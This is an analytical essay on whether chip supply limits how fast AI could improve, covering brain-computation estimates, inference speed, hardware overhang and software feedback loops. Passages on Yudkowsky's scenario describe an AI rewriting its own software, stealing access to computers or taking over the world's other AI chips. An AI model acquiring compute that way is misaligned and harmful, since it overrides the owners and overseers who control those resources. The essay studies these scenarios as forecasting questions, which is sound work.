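Moravec in 1988 and Bostrom in 1998 estimated the brain's computing power in order to forecast when machines would catch up with it. Machines were behind, and the question was by how many years. It helps to write the gap in orders of magnitude:

gap = log10(machine's throughput / brain's throughput)

Against 10^15 FLOP/s, a V100 has a gap of −1. A GB200 at 40% of its rating is just above zero, at +0.3, and Colossus 2 is at +5.9. Raising the brain estimate to 10^17 still leaves Colossus 2 at +3.9. To bring it back to zero, one has to suppose that matching a brain takes about 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith put the chance of needing more than that at under 10%. (On the figure extrapolated from Beniaguev and colleagues' network, the whole of Colossus 2 would fall short of one brain.)

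This matters to the constraint argument. If a human-level AI needs one brain-equivalent and its owner controls Colossus 2, the owner already has 880,000 times the throughput the AI needs. At one doubling every two years, chip progress would take almost 40 years to produce a gain that large on a fixed number of chips. If the AI needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the owner has 8,800 times the necessary throughput, which is equivalent to about 26 years of chip progress.

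The spare factor could be much smaller. The first human-level AI may well be an inefficient program that needs a hundred or ten thousand times as much computing as the brain figure. The owner may also use the machines for other work. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI. On the other hand, a developer can rent chips at many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. At 40%, that is about 1.4 million brain-equivalents. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, so an AI put to work on research might have had about half of it.

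A machine with more raw throughput than the brain can't necessarily do what the brain does. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but nobody had a program that could turn it into a mind. If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, software has been the missing part for a long time.

### Learning and running

So far the comparison concerns a mind that already knows what it knows. Learning takes computation too, and here the natural unit is a total number of operations instead of a rate. A billion seconds is almost 32 years, long enough for a person to grow up, finish an education and become good at a job:

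10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The largest training run known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times the total for a person's first three decades. The ratio is 50,000 if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s and 5 if it runs at 10^17, the two ends of Carlsmith's range. Developers do not always publish the size of their runs, and newer models may have used more. At 40% of its rating, Colossus 2 performs 10^24 operations, the human total, in about 19 minutes.

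Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and counting that as part of its training gives a far larger total. But the human genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse. It has about 3 billion letters, which hold at most 6 billion bits, and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome has less than one bit for every 10,000 of them. It can supply a layout, some instincts and a good way of learning. For a machine, those correspond more closely to the network's design and training method, which engineers work out before the run begins. On that view, a training run should be compared with a lifetime, though the engineers' failed experiments would then belong in the same category as evolution.

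The large ratio could mean that hardware is plentiful, since developers can put hundreds of human lifetimes of learning into one model. It could also mean that their methods are wasteful, since a leading model reads far more text than anybody could in a lifetime, while a person learns a language and a trade from much less. Both are probably true to some degree, and together they imply that a learning method as efficient as the brain's could do a great deal with existing machines.

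Once a model is trained, its developer can copy it onto as many chips as are available without paying for another training run, whereas every new doctor has to learn medicine from the beginning. Neither total reflects this advantage.

### Power

Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts for 880,000 brain-equivalents:

946 × 10^6 watts / 880,000 = about 1,075 watts each

The data centre needs about 54 times the brain's 20 watts for the same nominal amount of computing. Enough human brains to match its nominal computing would run on less than 18 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the IT power of a typical AI data centre, but Epoch AI finds that idle time and maintenance usually reduce average consumption to 60 to 80% of capacity, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

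| Brain estimate | Power per brain in Colossus 2 | Capital cost per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 11 watts | $400 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.1 kilowatts | $41,000 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 110 kilowatts | $4.1 million |

If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, as in the top row, the data centre already uses less energy than the brain for the same work. Colossus 2 does a little under 10^12 operations per joule and the brain uses 20 joules a second, so the two are equally efficient if matching the brain takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The claim that brains are far more efficient than computers therefore depends on an estimate of how much the brain computes, even when that estimate is unstated.

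A kilowatt of power is cheap, so I don't see why the brain's energy efficiency would mean that human-level AI must be a long way off, as people sometimes suggest.

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain-equivalent uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour, and a brain at 10^17 FLOP/s uses about $11. The hardware costs more than the power. Spread over five years of constant use, the $41,000 of hardware for the first comes to a little under a dollar an hour, and the $4.1 million for the second comes to about $93, which is in the range of a well-paid professional's wage.

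Power limits how many such minds can run at once. A million brain-equivalents take about a gigawatt, more than the city of San Diego draws on average, and a developer needs that much power available before it can use the chips.

### Counting agents

Another measure of the same hardware is how many copies of today's AI models it can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates this for the chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027. It defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

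Li and Bye start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They work out how many GB300s, or equivalent chips, those shipments would allow, then multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. They get tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the range as about 30 to 170 million.

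Agents can work through nights and weekends, so this many agents would work as many hours a week as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Some of this hardware does not exist yet, and slow data centre construction could delay it further.

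The choice of model thus changes the number of agents by a factor of between 11 and 63, while the number of brain-equivalents in the chips stays exactly the same. A brain-equivalent is a fixed amount of arithmetic. An agent uses whatever its model requires, and that can be much less. As a rule of thumb, a language model does two FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter it uses, the parameters being the numbers it learned in training. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second:

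2 × 10^11 FLOP × 50 per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

That is a hundredth of a brain-equivalent.

Arithmetic speed often isn't what limits how many AI agents a chip can run. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia results in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and one older H200 ran 1.4. The GB300 ran 41 times as many agents with about 2.5 times the 8-bit rating. Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from memory bandwidth and faster links between chips, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. A GB300 and its share of the server draw about 2 kilowatts, so 57.5 agents use about 35 watts each, not far from a brain's 20.

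Storage is another reason the two counts differ. Many agents can share one copy of a model's parameters, but each person has their own synapses. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 chips. Even if each had ten times the memory of a V100, the site could store the synapses of only 150 to 1,500 different brains at one byte per synapse, although it can do enough arithmetic for 880,000. It could get closer to 880,000 by running many copies of the same mind, each with its own short-term memory.

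Li and Bye compare working hours. They note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of the work varies. A hundred million agents may therefore be worth more or less than a hundred million people, depending on the job. If an agent running on 10^13 FLOP/s does a job as well as a person, that job does not need a whole brain-equivalent of computing power.

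## Why more throughput does not always mean faster thought

Colossus 2 has the raw throughput of 880,000 brains on the central estimate, but a human-level AI running there would not necessarily think 880,000 times as fast as a person. Its owner could use the hardware to run many copies of the AI, a larger AI, or the same AI at a higher speed. Copies are the easiest to add, since each extra chip can run another one. For a law firm with a thousand contracts to review, a thousand copies are about as good as one lawyer who works a thousand times faster. But on a proof in which every step builds on the one before, most of a thousand copies would have nothing to do. A larger AI might find a better proof, though it would usually take longer on each step.

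The constraint argument's first premise is that an AI's speed of thought rises only with computing power. Extra throughput often brings no extra speed, which is consistent with this premise. But an AI sometimes gets faster on the same throughput, which contradicts it.

### Neurons and clock ticks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor ticks about 2 billion times:

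2 × 10^9 / 200 = 10^7

More throughput does not necessarily mean that a mind on chips could think ten million times faster than a person. At that rate, it would get through a year of thought in about three seconds.

A chip does far less work in one clock tick than a brain does between two spikes of a single neuron. A neuron firing at its top rate spikes every 5 milliseconds. In that time, billions of other neurons are also active, and a brain at the central estimate does the equivalent of 5 × 10^12 operations. A GB200, rated at 5 × 10^15 operations per second, does about 2.5 million per tick, so it needs 2 million ticks, or one millisecond, to do the same work. Even at its full rating, it would run a brain-equivalent mind only five times faster than a brain does.

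A ten-million-fold speed-up would take ten million brain-equivalents of throughput, or 10^22 FLOP/s, which is more than four times the rating of Colossus 2. Signals would also have to cross the machine in about one tick, or half a nanosecond. Light travels only 15 centimetres in that time, and a data centre is hundreds of metres long.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard formulated what became known as the hundred-step rule. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in real time, such as recognising a face, can take at most about a hundred steps in a row. Billions of neurons may contribute to each step, but the brain has no time for a million steps in a row.

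Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers were available. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10^12 remarks, while a 2013 processor could run about 10^14 instructions in sequence in a day. Yudkowsky acknowledges that one instruction does far less than one remark, but he still expects very fast machine thinking eventually, because processors carry out sequential steps so much faster than neurons.

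Processors have almost stopped getting faster at running programs that can't be split up. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, cites Hennessy and Patterson's finding that by 2018 this speed was rising only 3% a year. At that rate, an AI that depended on it would take 78 years to become ten times faster, compared with the seven years that the constraint argument gives.

Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of internet users to discuss whether many minds can make up for the lack of a fast one. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its strongest members would have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. The game is weak evidence about AI because Kasparov could read the team's online discussions and most of the voters were not strong players, whereas all copies of a chess-playing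 AI would be equally strong. Copies could also share a complete analysis of a position, while the human players had to put theirs into words.

Even perfect cooperation has a limit, which engineers calculate with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of workers and p is the share of the job that they can do side by side. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI work on a project and can share out 95% of it. They finish 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095) = 19.6 times sooner than one copy would. Adding another thousand copies raises this to 19.8, and no number of copies can raise it above 20, because one copy still has to do the remaining 5% in order. Doubling the speed of every copy, on the other hand, doubles the speed-up to 39. (The law applies to a job of fixed size. A thousand copies that work on a thousand separate jobs lose nothing.)

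### Why a language model writes one token at a time

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, and most of these have a long chain of dependent steps built into the way they write. As *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains, a language model generates text one token at a time. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The chip passes the text so far, in the form of numbers, through the model's layers. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it.
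2. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The program picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text.
4. The chip starts again at the first layer with the longer text.

The chip can't start generating the tenth token of an answer until it has generated the ninth. It can process a prompt much faster than it can generate an answer, because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start and it can process them together.

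Each new token takes little arithmetic, about two FLOP per parameter. The slow part is usually getting the parameters to the arithmetic units. An H100 has 50 megabytes of fast cache on the chip itself, and a large model takes up many gigabytes, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from its main memory again for every token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for a single chip. The time per token is whichever of these is longer:

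- the model's size in bytes, divided by the memory bandwidth
- the FLOP needed for the token, divided by the chip's FLOP/s

Take Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. An H100 can move 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second and do 2 × 10^15 operations per second:

70 × 10^9 / (3.3 × 10^12) = 21 milliseconds to fetch the parameters

2 × 70 × 10^9 / (2 × 10^15) = 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic

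The chip can generate at most 47 tokens a second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If Nvidia gave it ten times as many arithmetic units and the same memory, the limit would still be 47.

Several chips can share the fetching. Each of eight chips holds an eighth of the model and needs only an eighth of the time to read it. But the chips then have to combine their results about four times in every layer, and Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so they exchange data 320 times per token. In Erdil's simplest model each exchange takes 2 microseconds × (√N − 1), where N is the number of chips. For this model, that gives:

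| H100s | Fetching parameters | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 ms | 0 | 47 |
| 8 | 2.7 ms | 1.2 ms | 262 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 308 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 208 |

The best number of chips is about 16. Beyond that, the chips lose more time exchanging results than they save on fetching data from memory, so the model slows down however much its owner spends. Erdil concludes that for anyone serving a model on many chips, delays in the links between them matter more than memory bandwidth.

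When the calculation also includes the time it takes to start each operation, the maximum is 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s. For the V100, which Nvidia released five years before the H100, the maximum is 105. The H100 does about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100, but the model's maximum speed is only 45% higher.

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same work, gives two rules of thumb. The top speed of a model that uses all its parameters for every token rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the number of parameters. A thousand times the memory bandwidth would make such a model ten times faster, and a model a hundred times larger would run at a tenth of the speed. The second rule fits the best times per token that Google's researchers achieved with three sizes of their PaLM model, which were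 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest model has 68 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 8 times as long per token, which is about the square root of 68.

Developers can weaken these limits in several ways. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the chip has fewer to fetch. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each drafted token, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double a large model's speed at no extra cost. Diffusion models start with a passage of blanks and fill in many at each pass. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison timed one of Google's diffusion models at 857 tokens a second, although Google compared its quality to that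 of one of the company's cheapest models.

### Faster on the same chips

Real systems often run well below the memory limit. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, consider a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together can read 64 terabytes per second from memory. GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, needs to read only about 21 gigabytes per token when stored at 4 bits per parameter, so the server could generate at most about 3,000 tokens a second. In practice chips come nowhere near this, because ordinary software runs the model as thousands of small programs and the chip loses time starting and stopping each one. Nvidia's memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but the delay before the first byte arrives hasn't improved.

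TileRT is software that runs the whole model as one continuous program. With short prompts and 8-bit parameters, it reached 494 tokens a second on a B200 server. The best result with conventional software at the same precision was 136 tokens a second, even though Shan and colleagues' comparison included newer Nvidia chips. This gain required no added throughput, so the first premise is false as it stands.

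TileRT gives up throughput for speed by serving one user at a time. A chip that fetches Llama 3 70B's parameters for one conversation can use them for others before fetching more. In the H100 example, fetching takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so in principle the chip could write for 300 users at 47 tokens a second each. In practice, the stored text of all those conversations would also take up memory and bandwidth. More arithmetic units would let the chip serve more users but would not give any of them a faster answer.

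An operator can run many slow conversations or a few fast ones. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The number of conversations per chip fell from about 236 to less than one, so making each copy ten times faster reduced the number of copies 300-fold.

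According to Amdahl's law, 300 slow copies will finish a project before a single copy that is ten times faster only if more than about 90% of the work can be divided among them.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a similar trade-off on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second in total, but each user got only 31.9 tokens a second and could wait nine seconds or more for the first one. With five requests at once, each user got 160.9 tokens a second and the total fell to 804.

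*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI built because FLOP/s leaves out memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the work of AI agents, though its 8-bit rating is only 2.5 times as high. Linking GB300s in groups of 72 instead of 8 nearly doubles the capacity of each chip. These gains are in the total work a chip can do for all its users, and an owner can use most of them to run more agents.

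### Keeping the model on the chip

A chip that holds the whole model in memory next to its arithmetic units doesn't have to fetch parameters from outside. Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. Shan and colleagues report that it has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer and a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 35 gigabytes. Reading it at that rate takes under 2 microseconds, so memory bandwidth would allow about 600,000 tokens a second. Cerebras ran a model of this size at about 2,000 tokens a second in 2024, so something other than bandwidth was limiting its speed. A token still has to go through the layers in order, however quickly the parameters arrive.

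On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. The Cerebras wafer is 57 times the size of an H100 processor but holds only about half as much data as the memory chips beside that processor. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which at 4 bits each would fill 12 wafers or 7 H100s. The 12 wafers have about a hundred times the total area of the 7 H100 processors. The stored text of each conversation also takes up memory, which limits the number of users. Specialised chips are also a riskier purchase. Shan and colleagues point out that owners of ordinary AI chips can switch them between fast and cheap service by changing the software, while owners of specialised chips may be left with idle machines if demand for speed falls.

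Customers pay extra for speed even when providers don't say how they achieve it. Willison reported that in February 2026 Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price.

The startup Taalas has built Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, into the circuits of a chip that runs it at 17,000 tokens a second. The chip can't run a different model, and Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. Taalas had also compressed many of the parameters to 3 bits each.

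### Measured speeds

Ordinary service from leading models is much slower. Cerebras, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at around 60 tokens a second and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 181. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras's hardware at 981 tokens a second, which Cerebras says is 23 times the speed of the median provider. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, also on Cerebras hardware and at first only for selected customers. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, which like Cerebras's hardware relies on on-chip memory, reaches up to 3,431 tokens a second on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, according to *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026).

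People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so these rates are about 3.3 and 5.3 tokens a second.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, ordinary service | about 60 | 18 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 181 | 54 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 225 | 140 |
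| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 | 180 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | up to 3,431 | 1,000 | 640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas's chip | 17,000 | 5,100 | 3,200 |

The two fastest entries are also the two smallest models. Llama 3.1 8B writes nearly 300 times as fast as GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 can solve many problems that Llama 3.1 8B would get wrong at any speed.

Counting steps instead of words gives a different result. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with about four multiplications that must happen in order, so Taalas's chip performs about 2 million sequential steps a second. That is about 20,000 times the hundred steps a second that neurons allow, but still far less than Bostrom's factor of ten million. Nobody knows, however, how many of a network's steps equal one of the brain's.

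Tokens per second is a poor measure of thinking speed, mainly because it leaves out how many tokens a task takes. In one of Artificial Analysis's tests, Kimi K2.6 read a 10,000-token prompt, reasoned about it and wrote a 500-token answer. This took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras's hardware and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service. At Cerebras's 981 tokens per second, writing the answer took only about half a second. The other five seconds went to reading and reasoning, enough time for up to 5,000 reasoning tokens, or ten for each token of the answer. A model that learned to reason in half as many tokens would think faster without producing more tokens per second. People also do much of their thinking without words, so their rate of speech doesn't measure their speed of thought.

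Faster thinking also helps less when an AI has to wait for other things. If a coding agent spends half its time waiting for tests to finish, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace. Physical experiments can take far longer than software tests.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei forecast that powerful AI would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Judged by words alone, ordinary service in 2026 is already at the lower end of this range, and Cerebras's is above it. But if a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, ordinary service, at 60 tokens a second, produces finished text at about the speed a person reads. Cerebras's more expensive service, at 981, produces it at about 17 times that speed, so only it falls within Amodei's range.

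Amodei also expected developers to run millions of copies of such an AI on the hardware used to train it. But the same chips could not run the most copies and also run each one at top speed. Given the tradeoff that Shan and colleagues measured, hardware that runs a million agents at 25 tokens a second each could run only about 3,300 at 260.

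## Whether AI can speed up without new chips

The constraint argument's fourth premise is that nothing gives large gains sooner than better chips do. Two possible exceptions are an AI spreading onto more existing chips and better software getting more work out of each chip.

Software has been improving faster than Moore's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. At that rate a tenfold gain takes two years, compared with nearly seven at the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years. At the low end of the estimate's range, 1.54-fold a year, it takes a little over five years.

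These gains mostly reduce the computing power an AI needs, so chips that once ran one copy can run ten. They also add some speed, since a model with a tenth of the parameters writes about three times as fast. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as it stands. Most of the debate is about one possible defense of the premise, which is that developers made these gains while rapidly buying chips and hiring researchers, and that software might improve much more slowly if the supply of chips stopped growing.

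### Hardware overhang

If more computing power exists when the first human-level AI appears than that AI needs, the excess is called a hardware overhang. The larger the overhang, the more an AI can grow before it needs new chips. The table compares two extreme cases, using the world's AI chips in late 2026, which do about 4 × 10^22 operations per second at 40% of their rated speed.

| | AI that needs a millionth of the world's AI computing power | AI that needs 90% of it |
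|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 4 × 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| GB200 chips for one copy | 20 | 18 million |
| Copies that Colossus 2 can run | 22,000 | 0 |
| Copies that all AI chips can run | 1 million | 1 |
| Wait for enough chips to run 1,000 copies | None | About 7 years |

Copying the first AI takes little time. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 minutes. Once the owner of Colossus 2 had cleared other work off the machines, 22,000 copies could run around the clock and work as many hours a week as about 92,000 full-time employees. This permits a fast take-off but doesn't guarantee one, because 22,000 workers of human ability would still have to discover how to build something better.

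The second AI uses nine-tenths of all AI chips, which leaves too few to run another copy. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, there will be enough for a second copy in about seven months. If the number of chips stays fixed and computing power grows only through Moore's law, reaching a thousand copies takes almost 20 years. However intelligent this AI is, its growth depends on the supply of chips unless it finds a way to run on less computing power. If it could do the same work with a hundredth of the computing power, the same chips could run about 110 copies.

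One objection to the idea of an overhang is that it presupposes software that can use the spare hardware, and nobody yet has a program that does everything a capable person can do. On this view, the 40 million brain-equivalents in the world's AI chips are not an overhang. The reply is that the overhang depends on how much hardware exists when the program arrives. Chips accumulate while researchers look for the program, so a delay in the software makes the overhang larger.

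The reply is weaker if developers depend on hardware to create the software. They often reach a new level of ability with a method that needs a lot of computing power, then find ways to reduce how much it needs. In that case, the first human-level AI might appear as soon as the largest machines can barely run it.

Current training methods make this less likely. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Spread over three months, that is 6.4 × 10^19 operations per second, enough to run 64,000 brain-equivalents once training is over. An AI that takes months to train on a huge cluster can usually run on a small part of it. The exception would be an AI that reached human level only by using enormous computing power on each answer, for example by writing thousands of drafts and choosing the best.

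### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky used Moore's law to argue for a rapid take-off. If human engineers double the speed of chips in two years, AI engineers running on the faster chips should need one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite.

By 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms and the spread of AI onto existing hardware to matter more than new chips. In his fast scenario, the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". It gets new processors later, after these quicker improvements have run out. On this version of the argument, the end of Moore's law would not prevent a fast take-off.

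One objection Yudkowsky found hard to dismiss is that the first such AI may already be using most of the available hardware. In late 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of the world's roughly 21 million H100-equivalents, or 8%. If a human-level AI filled all of OpenAI's chips, it could expand its hardware about twelvefold, or one order of magnitude, by taking over every other AI chip in the world, most of which other companies control and already use. It would have to get any further gains from software.

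### The software feedback loop

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, examine how far software could go without help from hardware. In their software feedback loop, AI systems do the research that improves training methods, data and ways of using a trained model. The improvements give the developer better AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and those go on to find further improvements. (They treat chip design and chip production as two slower loops.)

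Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends mostly on one number. Call it r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If AIs do all the research, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

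The factor 2^(1/r) is the growth in the research needed, and the 2 underneath is the growth in the workforce. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, about half the 8.4 months that one study found for past progress in training language models:

| r | Second doubling | Efficiency up 1,000-fold | Efficiency up a trillionfold |
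|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 months | About 6,000 years | Never, in practice |
| 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.1 years | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 2.4 months | 10 months | 10 months |

Published estimates cover both sides of the dispute. At the low end, the feedback loop of AI improving its own software stalls almost at once, so it doesn't undermine the argument that chips limit the speed of progress. At the high end, software improves by twelve orders of magnitude in less than a year on a fixed set of chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

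They put the total room for improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude (about 13 in their summary). They assume that training the first AI at the level of the best humans takes 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than a person's learning takes, and guess that software could become another seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. The guess of seven is very uncertain. The figure of five assumes that training this AI takes 200 times as much compute as the largest known run. If it took only as much as that run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the gap to the brain would be under three orders of magnitude and the total room would be nearer ten.

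The formula for r contains no delays, and in the bottom row of the table the fortieth doubling would take a few hundredths of a second. Real research has delays, and they can matter as much as the return on each round. Yudkowsky gives an example from physics, though he warns that it isn't an argument by analogy. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out promptly, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same return.

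In software research, the longest delay is training a new model, which Davidson and colleagues put at about three months. This is one reason they think a take-off in hours or days is very unlikely. They also expect shortages of computing power to slow a take-off, and they report that a model of take-off speeds predicts one lasting months even with very aggressive settings. They add that when they wrote, in March 2025, language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of the older debate, and no superintelligence had followed.

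Developers could train a model in less than three months, but they take that long because they want the best model their chips can produce. Running at 40% of its rated speed, Colossus 2 could repeat the largest known training run in about a week, and a method ten times as efficient would shorten that to less than a day. Developers can test some changes to an already trained model within a day. A take-off needs many rounds of improvement, so it still doesn't look possible within hours, but training time alone can't rule out a take-off within weeks.

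A companion study, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates the first year after AIs take over all the research, with hardware held constant. It concludes that AI progress averaged over the year could easily be three times as fast as in the recent past and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

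Davidson and colleagues also describe a less steady course, in which software quickly improves a thousandfold but its progress then slows, so further gains have to wait for new chips. In that case, the constraint argument would hold for all but the start of the take-off.

### Whether experiments cap the speed-up

AI researchers can't tell from reasoning alone which ideas will work. They have to test them by training models, which takes chips. A lab with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

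Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Applied to AI research, it is

pace = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute means the computing power available for experiments, and labour means all the thinking that people and AIs put into research. Both are set to 1 today, as is the pace. The weight α is 0.5 in the examples below. The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, like flour and eggs in a cake.

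Take ρ = −0.4, hold compute at 1 and multiply labour by 1,000. The labour term, 1,000^−0.4, is 0.063. The average of 1 and 0.063 is 0.532, and 0.532^(−2.5) is 4.9, so a thousand times the labour makes research 4.9 times as fast. With unlimited labour the labour term falls to zero, which leaves 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7. No number of AI researchers can exceed that, however quickly they think. (At ρ = −1 the formula turns into Amdahl's law for a job of which half can be shared out.)

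| AI research labour | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The ceiling applies to the speed of research, so software would keep improving after research reached it. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, research at that fixed speed would produce smaller and smaller improvements, and the loop would slow down.

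The value −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of American factories. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software take-off would end early. Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. He thinks AI research belongs near the top of this range or above it, most likely between −0.2 and 0.

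Part of the case is that factory studies are a poor guide. The ratio of workers to machines in these studies typically varies about twofold, while a take-off would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure only the effect of more workers, whereas AIs doing research could be cleverer and faster as well. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but the factory studies don't measure the effect of better workers.

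Davidson also argues that the formula should not treat the number of experiments as fixed just because the number of chips is. Researchers need experiments, and chips are only a way to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs grow, so the ceiling rises too.

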